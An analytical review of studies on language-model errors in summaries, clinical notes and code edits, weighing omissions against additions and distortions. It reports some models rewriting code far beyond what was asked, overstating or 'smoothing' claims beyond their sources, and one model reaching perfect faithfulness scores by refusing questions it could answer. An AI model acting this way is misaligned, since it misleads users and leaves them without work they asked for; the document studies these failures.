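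After the paper attracted attention, Laban and colleagues published clarifications in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and say it did not measure whether models completed their tasks or satisfied users. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34% over 20 edits, but at less than 1% on average for work in Python. They also note that their tool set-up was simple and that commercial products can limit the damage with verification steps.

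These points concern the amount of damage more than how much of it is corruption rather than deletion. If anything, verification might increase corruption's share further, because a program can easily check that a ledger still has 100 entries but has to compare the values themselves to catch a wrong amount.

The newest models in the study date from early 2026. OpenAI's scores improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the sixteen months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, and models released since then probably do less damage. If deletion has continued to shrink faster than corruption, corruption will make up an even larger share of the remaining damage, but this is an extrapolation from older models.

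### A form with a space for every fact

A similar pattern can appear in medicine when a form specifies what the model should record. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, ten pharmacists recorded simulated interviews with camera glasses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in set fields such as the patient's date of birth and allergies and each medicine's name, strength, dose and purpose. When given video, the model got 36 entries wrong and left out only 10.

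Most of the wrong entries were distortions. They included nine incorrect dates of birth, eight incorrect medicine names and eight incorrect strengths or forms, such as a 145 mg tablet recorded as 160 mg. At least one was an addition. The scribe gave pain as the reason for taking a medicine, although nobody in the recording had mentioned it.

In another case, a patient was allergic to prawns, but the scribe recorded no known allergies. The researchers counted this as a wrong entry. In a free-text note, the same lapse might have meant that allergies weren't mentioned, and a reviewer would have called it an omission. A form can turn an omission into a false statement, which partly explains why wrong entries outnumber missing ones here.

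The researchers also ran the same 100 interviews through the scribe with only the sound. This time 358 entries were missing and 52 were wrong. Most of the difference came from details that people could see on the packaging but didn't read out. The scribe got the strength and form of the medicine right 97% of the time with video and 28% of the time without it. The number of wrong entries changed much less, from 36 with video to 52 without it, and that difference was not statistically significant.

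With the same model and the same interviews, omissions rose from about a fifth of the errors to almost nine tenths. But many of the 358 missing entries were not strictly omissions, because the information wasn't in the source that the model received. The comparison therefore supports a narrower version of the view that models mostly distort. Once a model has the relevant information and has been told which facts to record, most of its remaining errors are wrong entries. The researchers had tuned their instructions for video, so the audio version might have done somewhat better with its own instructions.

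### Going further than the sources

Journalists also have to worry about text that gets every name and number right but misrepresents its sources. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, and asked them five questions. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents and cites them.

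The tools rarely invented people or figures. More often they added interpretations that the documents didn't support, such as that an article was written for a general audience. They also presented opinions as facts, including a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok. In one of the most serious errors, ChatGPT claimed that a ban would be a response to Chinese policy, but the document it cited contained no such claim. Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and 14% as alarming.

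The lost attributions are hard to classify. When the model omits "the senator said", it presents the senator's claim as the source's own. This seems to be a distortion, because the remaining sentence is wrong by itself. A reviewer who looked only for missing facts would probably not notice it.

Hagar and colleagues found that additions and distortions are common in such answers. They didn't count omissions, so their study can't show that additions and distortions are more common than omissions. One person did all the labelling, and the sample was small.

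Older research on multi-document summaries reported much higher hallucination rates. In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had five models summarize the information on a particular topic in a set of news articles or conversations. On average, hallucinations made up as much as 75% of a summary, and they were more likely towards the end. When the documents contained nothing on the topic, GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time.

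That last test can only reveal additions, because the right response is to report that there is nothing to summarize. The 75% figure also calls for caution, because when people examined more than 700 of the points in the summaries, most errors came from ignoring the instructions or being too generic rather than from making something up. These results are mainly of historical interest now, since GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, but they help explain why researchers worried about hallucinations first.

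### Changes that nobody asked for

A model editing a document can also do harm by changing parts that were fine. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for editing Office documents, gives the example of an analyst who wants one wrong electricity total corrected in a workbook and in the slides based on it. An agent that corrects only the workbook has under-edited, while one that makes all the corrections but also rewrites the raw records has over-edited. *EditPropBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific manuscripts. When a fact changes, it separately measures how many dependent sentences the model updates and how many unrelated sentences the model damages.

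Under-editing resembles an omission because the agent does too little, but the reader sees wrong content rather than a gap. For example, if a workbook's total changes and the agent doesn't update the slide that reports it, the old total stays on the slide and contradicts the workbook.

Researchers have measured over-editing most precisely in computer code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that worked and put one or two small bugs into each. Because they had created the bugs, they knew the smallest repair, which never affected more than two lines. In one example, changing a single line would have been enough. GPT-5.4 produced a working function, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other features that none of the tests required.

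Zhu and colleagues measured the excess as

$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

where $C$ is the function with the bug, $G$ the smallest repair, $M$ the model's repair, and $d$ the number of token changes needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A value of 0 means that the model changed no more than it had to. Across 50 combinations of frontier models and settings, the average was 0.195, so the models' changes exceeded the necessary ones by roughly a fifth of the function. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

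Reviewers checked 100 working repairs with a high excess. Of those they could classify, 82% contained clearly unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternatives. The measure counts deleted and replaced code as well as new code, so it shows that models rewrite too much, but only part of that rewriting is addition.

The models did better when Zhu and colleagues asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The original request had ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably interpret "complete" as a request to add something. As with omissions from summaries, some of the problem seems to come from instructions that don't specify what the user wants.

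### Code that should have gone

Models also tend to keep code that they should remove. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' fixes for real software problems with human developers' fixes. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, the models kept 28% to 35% of the code that the developers had deleted, though they had usually found the right file. In 29% of successful fixes, they kept the old logic and added a condition or fallback around it.

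A fix of this kind may still be good, since the developer's version isn't the only correct one. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore chose 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the developer's fix and added a check that fails if the old code is still there. They tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' fixes passed the original tests 63.2% of the time, but only 41.9% also passed the new check.

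This result fits the view that models add too much, though not perfectly. The leftover code was already in the source, so only the new condition around it is an addition in the usual sense. The result most clearly shows that models often work around a problem they could solve by removing something.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 tasks that require only removing code from a file. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate of the twelve models tested, at 79%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 74%. Across all twelve, 69.8% of the failures left behind some code that should have been removed.

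But GPT-5.6 Sol mostly made the opposite mistake. In 56% of its failures, it removed the right code but also removed code that should have stayed. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while tasks in which the model removed everything required but made some other wrong change rose from 14 to 32. Deleting code that should have stayed is an omission, so this result fits poorly with what DELEGATE-52 suggests, which is that better models make fewer omissions and their remaining errors are mainly additions and distortions.

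Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models' tendency to add comes partly from training. People tend to prefer adding to removing, the text that models learn from has the same bias, and ordinary software tests rarely check whether obsolete code is gone. In a small experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with extra examples of deletion, and incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% of tasks to 66.5%. Only about half of that improvement became correct edits, because the share of tasks in which the model deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%.

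## How the counting rules decide which error is commoner

Researchers can reach different conclusions about whether additions or omissions are more common in the same set of notes, depending on what they divide the error counts by and how they classify borderline cases. Studies can also easily disagree because they examine different tasks, such as clinical summaries and file edits.

### One set of notes, four answers

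Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments on notes from medical consultations. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, mostly from mock visits to a primary care doctor. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes, and its instructions changed between experiments.

The researchers recruited 50 doctors to check the notes on a platform called CREOLA. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence. They labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant and the note didn't include it. A senior clinician settled any disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

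"Hallucination" here covers additions and distortions. Of the 191 hallucinations in the notes, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations of something relevant, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes a product that writes such notes, and the senior clinicians who settled disagreements were on its team. The company had an interest in showing that its instructions reduced errors, but no obvious interest in making one kind of error look more common than the other.

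The doctors found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 note sentences and 1,712 omissions in 49,590 transcript sentences. They rated 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions as major. Hallucinations and omissions can be compared in four ways using these figures.

| What is compared | Omissions | Hallucinations | Omissions to hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, per note | 3.80 | 0.42 | 9.0 to 1 |
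| All errors, per sentence checked | 3.45% | 1.47% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Major errors, per note | 0.64 | 0.19 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Major errors, per sentence checked | 0.58% | 0.65% | 0.9 to 1 |

Omissions outnumber hallucinations nine to one, but major hallucinations have a higher rate than major omissions, so people can cite a correct figure whichever error they think is the main problem.

### What the errors are divided by

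The rates have different denominators because the doctors looked for the two errors in different texts. They found hallucinations by reading the note, which averaged 29 sentences, and omissions by reading the transcript, which averaged 110. Dividing each count by the number of sentences checked is reasonable if the rates are kept separate. The hallucination rate of 1.47% is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence in a note is unsupported, which is useful to a doctor reading the note. The omission rate is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence in the transcript should have been in the note but wasn't.

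The trouble starts when someone compares the two.

$$\frac{1712/49590}{191/12999}=\frac{1712}{191}\times\frac{12999}{49590}\approx 9.0\times 0.26\approx 2.3$$

The factor of 0.26 is just the length of the notes divided by the length of the transcripts. If the doctors and patients had made more small talk, the omission rate would have been lower, even though the notes would have been missing the same facts.

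Dividing both error counts by the same denominator removes this factor. The simplest common denominator is the number of notes, as in the first and third rows of the table. Another is the number of facts on a fixed list that the output should contain, such as the 2,160 fields that the camera-equipped scribe had to fill in. A common denominator cancels out when one rate is divided by the other, so the ratio of the rates equals the ratio of the raw counts, which is nine to one for Asgari and colleagues' notes.

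Still, nine to one probably overstates how much more common omissions are, because a transcript sentence usually contains less information than a note sentence. For example, "Any allergies? No. None at all." is three sentences but one fact. There were 3.8 transcript sentences for every note sentence. If each missing fact had taken up that many sentences, the 1,712 omitted sentences would amount to only about 450 missing facts, and the ratio would be back to 2.3 to 1. That ratio is too low, because much of a consultation consists of greetings and remarks like "okay" that convey no medical facts. The true ratio is probably between 2.3 to 1 and 9 to 1.

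For major errors, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.9 to 3.4. Major hallucinations would be more common than major omissions only if the average missing fact took up more than 3.4 transcript sentences. Most facts probably take up fewer, so major omissions were probably more common too, though not by much.

Other researchers have confused the two denominators. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites the 3.45% and the 1.47% as though both came from a review of nearly 13,000 note sentences. At 3.45%, that would mean about 450 omissions, but the doctors marked 1,712.

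That paper's own measurements use denominators that have the opposite effect, making omissions look worse than hallucinations. It calculates recall from the clinician's note, which averages 19.1 claims, and precision from the model's note, which averages 36.9. One missing claim therefore lowers recall by about 5 percentage points, while one unsupported claim lowers precision by less than 3. Hallucinations look worse in Asgari and colleagues' data, where one omission adds about 0.9 points to a note's omission rate and one hallucination adds about 3.5 points to its hallucination rate.

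### Notes, comments and complaints

Many studies record only whether a note contains a given kind of error, which narrows the gap between more and less common errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians reported whether each type of error was present, so a note with six omissions counted the same as a note with one. If the errors Asgari and colleagues found had been scattered over the notes at random, about 98% of notes would have had at least one omission and 35% at least one hallucination, a ratio of 2.8 to 1 rather than the 9 to 1 found by counting every error. This is only an illustration, since real errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, but it may partly explain why the gap in the physician survey (64 notes to 41) was fairly small.

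*One note in three* (2026), the companion to Fox and colleagues' study of LLM judges, tests three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. It reports a verified omission in 15.4% of notes and compares this with the 18% in the physicians' survey, because both are shares of notes. It rules out comparing either figure with Asgari and colleagues' rates per sentence, another audit's 26.3% of note elements, or a third audit's 23.6 errors per case. It also treats any type of error nobody looked for as unmeasured rather than zero. Many studies of hallucination would need the same rule, because a study that doesn't look for omissions will report none.

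Counts of complaints can mislead in a different way, because users may not complain most about the notes with the most errors. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compares users' comments on AI-written notes with scores from automated judges. Users commented on omissions in 62 notes and on hallucinations in 23. By the judges' scores, the notes with complaints about omissions were missing 27% of the relevant facts, and the other notes were missing 25%. The notes with complaints about hallucinations had a smaller share of unsupported sentences than the others, 4.5% compared with 8.5%. The judges may also have made mistakes, particularly about omissions. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about counts of comments such as Kahl and colleagues' 46 to 5.

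Counting hallucinations per document tends to favour short summaries, even if each sentence is no more reliable. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a shorter summary has fewer words in which a hallucination can occur. A length limit reduced one Llama model's unfaithfulness from 9.0% to 5.6%, but Jais-70B's rose from 15.7% to 18.2%.

### How the instructions changed both errors

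Asgari and colleagues wanted to find better instructions for their product, so they also reported several experiments separately. The ratio of additions to omissions in these experiments depended heavily on what they asked the model to do.

In experiment 3, GPT-4 got a template for the note and an instruction to add nothing that wasn't in the transcript. The instructions in experiment 8 kept this ban but also asked for all important negative findings (such as the absence of fever), exact quantities, and medicines in a fixed format, and they allowed the model to mark the status of a problem as "unknown". In experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from that list. Experiments 6 to 11 included four attempts at notes in a structured format that medical record software can read. By experiment 11, the instructions for these notes also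 contained detailed rules on style and headings.

| Experiment (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: template with more specific rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list of facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: structured format | 4, including minor ones | 61 | 130 |
| 11: structured format with more specific rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

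The model was the same throughout, but the balance of errors varied between experiments. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by six to one in experiment 3, about two to one in experiment 5 and ten to one in experiment 8. Experiment 11 had two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

The totals for all 450 notes therefore depend on which experiments the company ran. Experiment 5 was one of 18 but produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. If its notes and transcripts were of about average length, leaving it out would change the rates for major errors to roughly 0.51% for omissions and 0.48% for hallucinations, so omissions would be more common by that measure too. The totals also include a set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, and an experiment that tested how well a second pass by the model could repair a bad note. Because the totals reflect the work of developing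 a product, they don't estimate how often a typical scribe makes each kind of error.

### Whether fewer omissions must mean more hallucinations

Major hallucinations and major omissions both fell between experiments 3 and 8, and both rose between experiments 3 and 5. So a model can reduce one kind of error without making more of the other, even though including more gives it more chances to be wrong and saying only what it is sure of means leaving things out.

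The samples are small, so a fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could easily be chance. The fall in omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing, but it comes from only 25 notes. The increases in experiment 5 are larger and less likely to be chance. The researchers also changed several parts of the instructions between experiments 3 and 8, so it isn't clear which change helped.

The likeliest explanation for experiment 5 is that the extra step gave the model another chance to make mistakes. If it dropped a fact from the list, the fact could not reach the note, and if it separated a symptom from its context, it might connect the symptom to the wrong problem later. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts first helped models to check notes, so the same technique can help a checker and hurt a writer. (They also used much newer models.)

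Some changes do reduce one error but increase the other. Experiment 8 had fewer omissions than the company's original instructions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), which tested models on questions about long documents, gives a clearer example. Telling the models not to make anything up raised their faithfulness scores to nearly perfect. But a model can score 100% for faithfulness by refusing every question, and in difficult cases ChatGPT-5-mini achieved its score by refusing to answer even when the document contained the answer.

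The difference seems to be that "Don't make anything up" makes a model less likely to state things in general, including true things, so omissions can rise as hallucinations fall. "Record whether the patient has any drug allergies" adds missing information about the task, which can prevent an omission without making the model more likely to guess. A trade-off between omissions and hallucinations may be unavoidable for a model that already has perfect instructions, but GPT-4's instructions in experiment 3 were evidently far from perfect.

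### When a missing word makes a false claim

Even with the same denominator, researchers have to decide how to classify each error. Suppose Mrs Hall's hospital note says that her X-ray possibly showed fluid around the lung, and the summary says that it showed fluid. The summary left out the word "possibly", so the error looks like an omission. But the summary also makes a claim that the note doesn't support, so someone checking it against the note would call the error a hallucination.

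Published rules disagree about such cases. The annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a summary sentence as factually consistent if it omits specific details or uses broader terms but keeps the original meaning. An annotator who doesn't think "possibly" is essential to the meaning could accept the sentence about Mrs Hall's X-ray. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) instead counts omitting a qualifier as a type of hallucination. To test for it, the researchers ask for documents full of phrases like "subject to regulatory approval", in which replacing "may acquire" with "will acquire" changes the meaning.

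Other researchers use or suggest a separate category. Hagar and colleagues counted lost attributions as hallucinations but often had to label them "miscellaneous", and they suggest a separate label. Fox and colleagues have a category for "hardened uncertainty", in which a doctor's guess becomes a definite diagnosis. In one collection of 53 notes by human clinicians, it was the third most common discrepancy, after missing facts and outright errors.

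*Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies define hallucination narrowly as factual inaccuracy, while others include omissions. When a study includes omissions, its published hallucination rate could consist mostly of missing content.

### Broader conclusions in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that lost qualifiers were common in summaries of scientific papers, so they could affect the overall comparison. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and three versions of Claude. Most were based on a set of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were based on full medical articles.

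They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop a limit on who or what the result applies to, so that a finding about a study's participants becomes a statement about people in general. It can change the past tense, which describes what happened in one study, to the present tense. It can also turn a finding into a recommendation.

In one example, a trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the length of the trial. But nothing in the conclusion that the model summarized corresponds to the word "safe", so it seems to be an addition in the ordinary sense.

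Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. After a simple request for a summary, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. The summaries rarely lacked a broad conclusion when the abstract had one. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Those experts were writing for other experts, which probably made them more careful.

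When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 46 broad conclusions to 87 and ChatGPT-4o from 65 to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they didn't test this explanation.

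Part of the result depends on a strict rule about tense. One example is a summary saying that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said that it did not do so in the study. Many editors would accept that as normal style. In the detailed figures for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion always equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Someone who considers the change of tense harmless would therefore have to recount the errors and would probably find fewer, though the dulaglutide summary would still be wrong.

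Peters and Chin-Yee are right to say both that models may omit details that limit the scope of a conclusion and that the result is a subtle form of hallucination.

### Later tests of lost qualifiers

The closest later test is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. One radiology report said that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to a lung disease, and the rewrite said it was.

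Between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, depending on the model and the task. Most of the models increased it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it, though Llama 3.3 did the opposite on radiology reports. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

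Belem and colleagues, like Peters and Chin-Yee, found that models tend to strengthen claims, but the two studies disagree about what helps. In news rewriting, Belem and colleagues reduced the changes from 64.3% to 41.9% by instructing models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty. Removing randomness from the model's word choices made the problem worse in their study but reduced broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's. The studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result refutes the other. The warning against asking for accuracy doesn't seem to apply to every model and wording.

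Certainty is also hard to judge. When 129 people compared some of the same sentences, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, but the percentages are still rough estimates.

Newer systems still overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines reports that AI agents write after reading many documents. It calls a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One model searched the cited documents for support, another searched them for exceptions and counterevidence, and a judge scored each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

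On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's claims scored 3 or higher, a level Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. The share was about 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, around 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some of these misleading claims came from not reading enough rather than from careless rewriting, since one agent opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

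Singha Roy and colleagues classify smoothing as a special case of hallucination, although the judge looks for claims that omit or understate conditions in the evidence. That choice greatly affects the count. On one set of questions, 51.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims scored 3 or higher, but none scored 5, the level that includes pure hallucination, so a researcher looking only for inventions would find almost nothing wrong with the same reports.

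### Moving borderline cases from one group to the other

Asgari and colleagues sorted omissions by the part of the note they affected, so the published figures don't show how many involved a lost qualifier. But their totals can show how much the comparison between omissions and hallucinations would change if some of the 1,712 omissions were sentences that appeared in the note without an important qualifier, and another team counted those as hallucinations.

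| Omissions counted as hallucinations instead | Ratio of omissions to hallucinations, by count | By rate per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 10% (171) | 4.3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20% (342) | 2.6 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

Hallucinations were so rare that reclassifying a tenth of the omissions as hallucinations nearly doubles the hallucination count and cuts the ratio of omissions to hallucinations by more than half. Hallucinations would become the more common error by rate per sentence once about 12% of omissions were reclassified, and by count once about 44% were. A change of 44% is hard to believe for medical notes, where most omissions are probably whole facts, but it seems possible for summaries of scientific papers, where dropped limits and conditions are much more common.

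Some errors counted as hallucinations could also be counted as omissions. If a patient complains of tiredness and the note says "no other symptoms", the model has left out the tiredness, but the doctors would have had good reason to call the sentence a hallucination because it denies something the patient said. The 56 negations in Asgari and colleagues' data may include several cases like this. If all 56 counted as omissions, the ratio of omissions to hallucinations by count would rise from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

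## Which errors do more harm and which get noticed

The more common error isn't necessarily the more damaging one. The damage also depends on how bad each error is and on whether anyone corrects it in time. For either kind of error, the total is roughly

$$\text{total harm}=n\times(1-c)\times h$$

where $n$ is the number of errors, $c$ the share that someone catches, and $h$ the average harm from an error that nobody catches. In clinical notes, omissions usually have the larger $n$. People who worry more about additions tend to argue that $h$ is larger for them, because a false statement gives the reader something to act on. People who worry more about omissions tend to argue that $c$ is smaller for them, because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to question.

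### How harmful each error is

A doctor who reads an invented diagnosis may treat it, and later notes may repeat it. An omission is sometimes harmless, because a doctor who needs to know which medicines a patient takes can ask. But the doctor will only ask if they suspect something is missing.

Whether an addition or an omission does more harm depends largely on the fact involved. A patient whose summary invents a penicillin allergy may get a second-choice antibiotic, but one whose summary omits a real allergy may get penicillin and have a severe reaction. An invented X-ray appointment wastes a morning, while a missing one could delay the discovery of a tumour. With warfarin, either error could be dangerous, because omitting it hides a risk of bleeding and inventing it might lead someone to prescribe it.

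*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* gives separate harm ratings for omissions, inaccuracies (mostly distortions) and hallucinations (additions). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and 22 attending physicians compared its versions with the physicians' originals without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them also looked for errors, with two checking each text against the notes from the stay. They scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 4 or more meant it could cause permanent harm.

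| Error | Model, 100 summaries | Scoring 4 or more | Physicians, 100 summaries | Scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 175 | 5 | 86 | 5 |
| Inaccuracies | 93 | 1 | 65 | 0 |
| Hallucinations | 23 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

The model averaged 2.91 errors per summary and the physicians 1.82, mainly because the model left out twice as much. The model's average error was about as harmful as the physicians' (1.35 against 1.34). Reviewers gave the model's summaries a higher score for overall harm, 0.84 against 0.36, probably because they contained more errors. Both overall scores are below 1, the score for mild and passing distress or inconvenience. The reviewers had no clear preference between the two sets of summaries.

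Ten of the eleven errors that could have caused permanent harm were omissions. Omissions made up about 55% of all errors, so if the kind of error made no difference, about six of the eleven would have been omissions. This suggests that omissions were more harmful individually as well as more common, but eleven errors are too few to be confident.

Other studies rated hallucinations as severe more often than omissions. Draper and colleagues' doctors rated 19% of hallucinations and 5% of omissions as severe, and in Asgari and colleagues' study, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major. The disagreement with the San Francisco reviewers probably comes partly from what counted as an omission. Draper and colleagues counted any missing clinical detail, which included many trivial omissions and lowered the average severity. The San Francisco reviewers recorded fewer than two omissions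 per summary of a whole hospital stay, so they were probably noting only the ones that bothered them.

The documents also have different readers. A discharge summary goes to a doctor who wasn't at the hospital and may have little else to rely on. The first reader of a scribe's note is the doctor who saw the patient.

Some of the physicians' 31 hallucinations may have been true, because a physician writing a summary may know things that are not in the notes. The harm scores are estimates of what an error could do, not records of what happened to patients.

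### What doctors catch

Stanford University described the summaries in its pilot as safe with rare errors, although physicians had reported omissions in a quarter of the drafts they gave feedback on. Physicians could edit or ignore the drafts, so the safety of the final summaries depended on their review as well as on the model.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, many of the missing items in that pilot were events that happened after the model wrote its overnight draft, or lab and pathology results that the hospital stored outside the notes. The model never received this information, so these aren't strictly omissions, but they show why it matters who reviews the draft. The treating doctor probably knows what happened that morning, while the family doctor who later reads the summary has no reason to think anything is missing.

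A pilot at the New York hospital system NYU Langone suggests that reviewers also let visible errors through. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, residents (doctors in specialist training) edited two drafts for each of 100 admissions, one written by a language model and one by a physician. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Their edits altered the meaning of the model's drafts by 2.4% and of the physicians' drafts by 4.9%.

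Attending physicians then compared the edited versions. They rated those that began as model drafts more complete than the others and about as concise. But they flagged more inaccuracies in them, as Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports. William Small, who led the study, thinks polished writing can convince clinicians that the content is correct. This tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is usually called automation bias.

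The lighter editing is weak evidence for this by itself, because a more complete draft needs less work. The errors that remained are better evidence, but the model's drafts may have had more errors to begin with. In that case, the residents could have caught the usual share and still left more errors in the final text.

Still, the pilot weakens the argument that additions and distortions are safer because readers can see them. A plausible false statement is easy to miss, and a busy reader may not check it. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its summaries to the original note. These links should help readers catch additions and distortions, but not omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link.

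Researchers can more directly measure what reviewers catch by planting errors. In the most relevant of the published results that Fox and colleagues collected, physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. In another study, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the words missing from radiology reports, but that task is easier because a missing word can leave a visibly broken sentence.

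Only the study of patient messages compared the two kinds of error, and it found no sign that people are worse at noticing omissions. This is evidence, though not very strong, against a common argument that omissions are more serious because they are harder to notice. A physician can often tell from a patient's question what the reply should cover, but it is probably much harder to notice that a summary has left out one sentence from a long hospital record.

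In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool can help with this. The tool highlights source sentences that a summary seems to have left out and summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians who had the source but no highlighting found 50.4% of the omissions. With the highlighting, they found 60.3% and took no longer. The highlighting raised total coverage during the review to 79.0%, but that figure apparently also includes omissions that the tool highlighted and the clinicians didn't report. The clinicians may have overlooked some of these highlights or disagreed that the facts belonged in the summary.

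### What automatic checkers catch

*One note in three* gives a practical reason for automatic checks: scribes produce so many notes that doctors will struggle to keep checking each one properly before signing it. However, language models do seem to be worse at noticing omissions than additions.

AbsenceBench, by Fu and colleagues, tests whether models can name the lines missing from a document. It uses poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100 across the three, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens on documents that averaged 2,700 tokens. The models may have been partly rewriting the original to find the gaps.

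Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least on poems and number sequences, which suggests that a single lost fact is especially hard to find. Fu and colleagues suggest that consecutive missing lines are easier because a model can recite them in one go. They think the underlying problem is that attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input, can only match text that is there.

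This weakness needn't matter when the output keeps the source's wording, because an ordinary file-comparison program can find every deleted line. Such a program is no use for a summary or a clinical note, which rewords everything. Fox and colleagues tested this harder case in August 2026.

To get notes that were certain to lack a particular fact, the researchers first had a model list the facts that each consultation transcript established, then repaired a clinician's note until it contained all of them. They then made copies with one fact removed, or with something added or altered. A panel of models checked each removal, and 44% of the attempts to completely remove a fact failed, mostly because the fact was still somewhere else in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The main test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content and 112 complete notes.

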